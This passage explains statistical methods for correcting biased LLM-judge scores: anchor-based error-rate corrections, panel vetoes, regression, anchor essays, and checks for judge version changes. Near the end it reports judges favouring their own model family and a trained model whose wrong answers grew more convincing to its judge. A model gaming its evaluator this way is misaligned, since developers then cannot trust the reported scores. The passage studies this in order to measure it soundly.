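Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated judges with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%, using 1,000 test answers and 200 anchors. Their 95% confidence intervals, which include small adjustments for limited samples, contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true share.

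For the much more lenient judge in the worked example, the same numbers of answers and anchors, with the anchors split equally between good and bad, give an interval from about 75% to 100%, which is almost useless. If people graded 200 of the model's answers instead, they would know its true share of good answers to within about 4 points.

The mix of anchors can be improved. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot sample, such as ten good and ten bad answers, to get a rough idea of the judge's rates. The developer then chooses the rest by the rule

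bad anchors / good anchors = (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *N*)/(1 − *P*))

For the lenient judge, the rule gives about one bad anchor for every four good ones. This reduces the standard error by about 15% compared with an equal split, which is useful but not enough to make the estimate precise.

When does the correction beat spending the same human labels on the test answers directly? Suppose that the judge's two rates are equal, at *r*, that the judge can mark unlimited answers, and that the anchor set is large and has the same mix as the test. The correction then gives the smaller variance if

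*r*(1 − *r*)/(2*r* − 1)² < *s*(1 − *s*)

A judge that is right 85% of the time never meets this condition. One that is right 90% of the time meets it for models whose true share is between 17% and 83%, and one that is right 95% of the time meets it for models between 6% and 94%. Better models therefore require more accurate judges.

Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. None met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. Even the small GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Chatbot Arena users may disagree about which answer is better, so no judge could predict every vote.

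This comparison leaves out another advantage of the correction, which is that a developer can use the same anchor set to correct the scores of many models, whereas human graders have to start again with each one. The formula still works if a new model is much better or worse than the models that supplied the anchors, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same.

A simpler correction doesn't have this property. Suppose a developer measures the judge's average error on the weaker model from the worked example, which is right 60% of the time but scores 87.6%. The developer then subtracts those 27.6 points from the better model's 94.4% and reports 66.8%, when the true figure is 92.5%. A popular method called prediction-powered inference is based on this kind of subtraction, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of good answers changes.

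### Vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried two ways of improving the 14 lenient judges of code feedback. A majority vote was off by as much as 14.8 percentage points for one of the six models that people had checked. Much of this error came from missing verdicts, and repairing them reduced the largest error to 4.8 points.

They then had the panel reject any piece of feedback that at least four of the 14 judges called invalid. This minority veto reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but it still let most invalid feedback through. The panel's true negative rate rose only from 19.2% to 30.9%. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback had been accepted by all 14 judges, so no veto could have caught it.

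The total was accurate because the errors cancelled. For a model whose feedback is 92.5% valid, the panel wrongly rejects about 4.2% of all items and wrongly accepts about 5.2%. At the same error rates, the panel would accept 85% of items if only 60% were valid. The threshold of four suits models about as good as the ones Jain and colleagues used to choose it, and they acknowledge that they needed human labels to do so.

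A panel also depends on its members making different mistakes. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. That would keep three near-copies of one model from counting as three of the four votes needed for a veto, but it can't expose a mistake that every judge makes.

The second method was a regression on 196 pass rates, one for each combination of 14 judges and 14 models. Jain and colleagues looked for the true share of valid feedback for each model, and the two rates for each judge, that best explained all the pass rates together. Without human labels, the regression had an error of up to 15.8 points, because a lenient panel and a set of excellent models produce much the same pass rates. Adding labels for one model made the regression as accurate as the best veto, and adding labels for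 five reduced the error to 1.2 points.

The regression's 1.2-point error isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, because the 1.2 is the average of six errors and the 2.8 is the largest of six. Each of the regression's errors came from calibrating on five of the six labelled models and testing on the remaining one. The models were so alike that guessing each one was as good as the average of the other five would have produced an average error of 2.3 points without any judges. The regression roughly halves that error, a real but modest gain for labels that took an estimated 200 hours of expert work.

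### Anchor essays

For scores on a scale, the simplest correction is to have a judge mark some anchor essays that humans have also marked, subtract its average from the human average, and add the difference to its later scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* tried this on the Brazilian essays. Without correction, the judges' typical error (root mean square) was 191 points out of 1,000. It fell to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the improvement came from the first 10.

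The table compares this with more complicated corrections, all based on 100 anchors. The last two columns concern Amazon's Nova Lite (a severe judge) and a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Typical error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Add a constant | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Add a constant and stretch the scale | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Match the whole distribution of human scores | 178 | 14% | 14% |

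Adding a constant helped hundreds of students who deserved to pass, but it also passed many who didn't. About a quarter of all essays still ended up on the wrong side of the pass mark. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays, such as when a judge gives a high score to one that the human marker found dull, and no adjustment to the whole scale can remove it. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the human marker, since each essay had only one human score.

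Adding a constant also can't correct compression. If we add 88 points to every score to remove the judges' average severity, the weakest fifth of essays go from 62 points too high to 150 too high, and the strongest fifth are still 128 too low. Regression to the mean exaggerates these figures, but if a judge really does compress its scores, the correction would still make it less accurate on weak essays and leave strong ones scored too low.

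Stretching the scale, which should in principle fix this, lowered the error in the audit by only a further 6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Matching the whole distribution did worse than a constant correction, because 100 essays are too few to estimate the distribution's shape and the correction fitted noise in the sample. Stretching also cannot separate good work from bad if a judge gives both the same average score, as Llama 4 Scout did with research papers.

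### Checking for a new version

A correction applies only to the version of the judge it was measured on. In the essay audit, scores fell by 133 points when the judge changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to version 4.6, and a correction measured on 4.5 would have removed none of that fall. Anchoring each version separately on 100 essays removed the false decline on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of cases.

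The developer first has to notice that the judge has changed. The audit had both versions score the same anchor essays and tested whether the average difference was larger than chance would produce. With 20 essays, this detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of cases. The test is sensitive because it compares the two scores given to each essay, so differences in quality between essays cancel out.

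The test missed the smallest change, a fall of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus. Suppose the change varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 50 points. The average over 20 essays then has a standard error of 11 points, so a fall of 19 could be chance. The audit found that about 100 essays were enough, which would reduce the standard error to 5 points.

A developer could instead monitor how well the judge agrees with human scores, but this was less sensitive, detecting the 133-point change 77% of the time with 20 essays. It also doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient, which the developer needs to know to correct its scores. With either method, the developer should save the old version's scores on the anchor set, because the provider may withdraw that version before anyone compares the two.

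### When a correction fails

All these methods assume that the judge makes the same errors on new work as on the anchors, but favouritism breaks this assumption. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers and found that some, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models.

Correcting scores can increase the advantage a judge gives to models from its own family. Suppose the judge in the worked example rejects 25% of most models' bad answers but only 15% of those from its own family. For a model from that family that is right 80% of the time, this raises the pass rate from 91.8% to 93.8%, an advantage of 2 points. Applying the formula with the usual 25% then gives an estimate that 89.5% of the model's answers are right, which increases the advantage to 9.5 points.

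A developer can measure the two rates separately for each family. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this for any feature that affects a judge's errors, such as answer length, and then averaging the corrected results. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical model that lets researchers estimate a grader's biases while answering their main question. Either approach needs enough human labels to cover each group.

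The human labels can also be wrong, and then the correction reproduces their errors. Suppose people mislabel 5% of answers at random, and a perfect judge grades a model that is right 92.5% of the time. About 39% of the answers that people call bad are actually good. The judge correctly passes these, so its true negative rate appears to be only 61%. The formula then lowers the judge's accurate score of 92.5% to 88.3%, the share of answers that people would call good.

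Training a model against the judge does the most damage to a correction. An analyst who expects investors to discount a rating may exaggerate more to compensate. There is no reason to expect this from an AI judge that has no information about the correction, but training keeps moving the model towards whatever answers the judge passes. In Zhou's maths experiment, the original judge's true negative rate fell from 35% to 11% as the model's wrong answers became more convincing, although the judge hadn't changed.

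Suppose this judge passes 96% of correct answers and the model is right 20% of the time both before and after training. Before training, the judge passes 71.2% of all answers, and the formula correctly gives 20%. After training, it passes 90.4%, and the formula gives 82% if it still uses the rates measured before training.

The developer could label a new anchor set from the trained model's answers and measure the rates again. But the slope would be only 0.96 + 0.11 − 1 = 0.07, so each point of error in the pass rate would become about 14 points in the corrected score. Having people grade the answers directly would be better.
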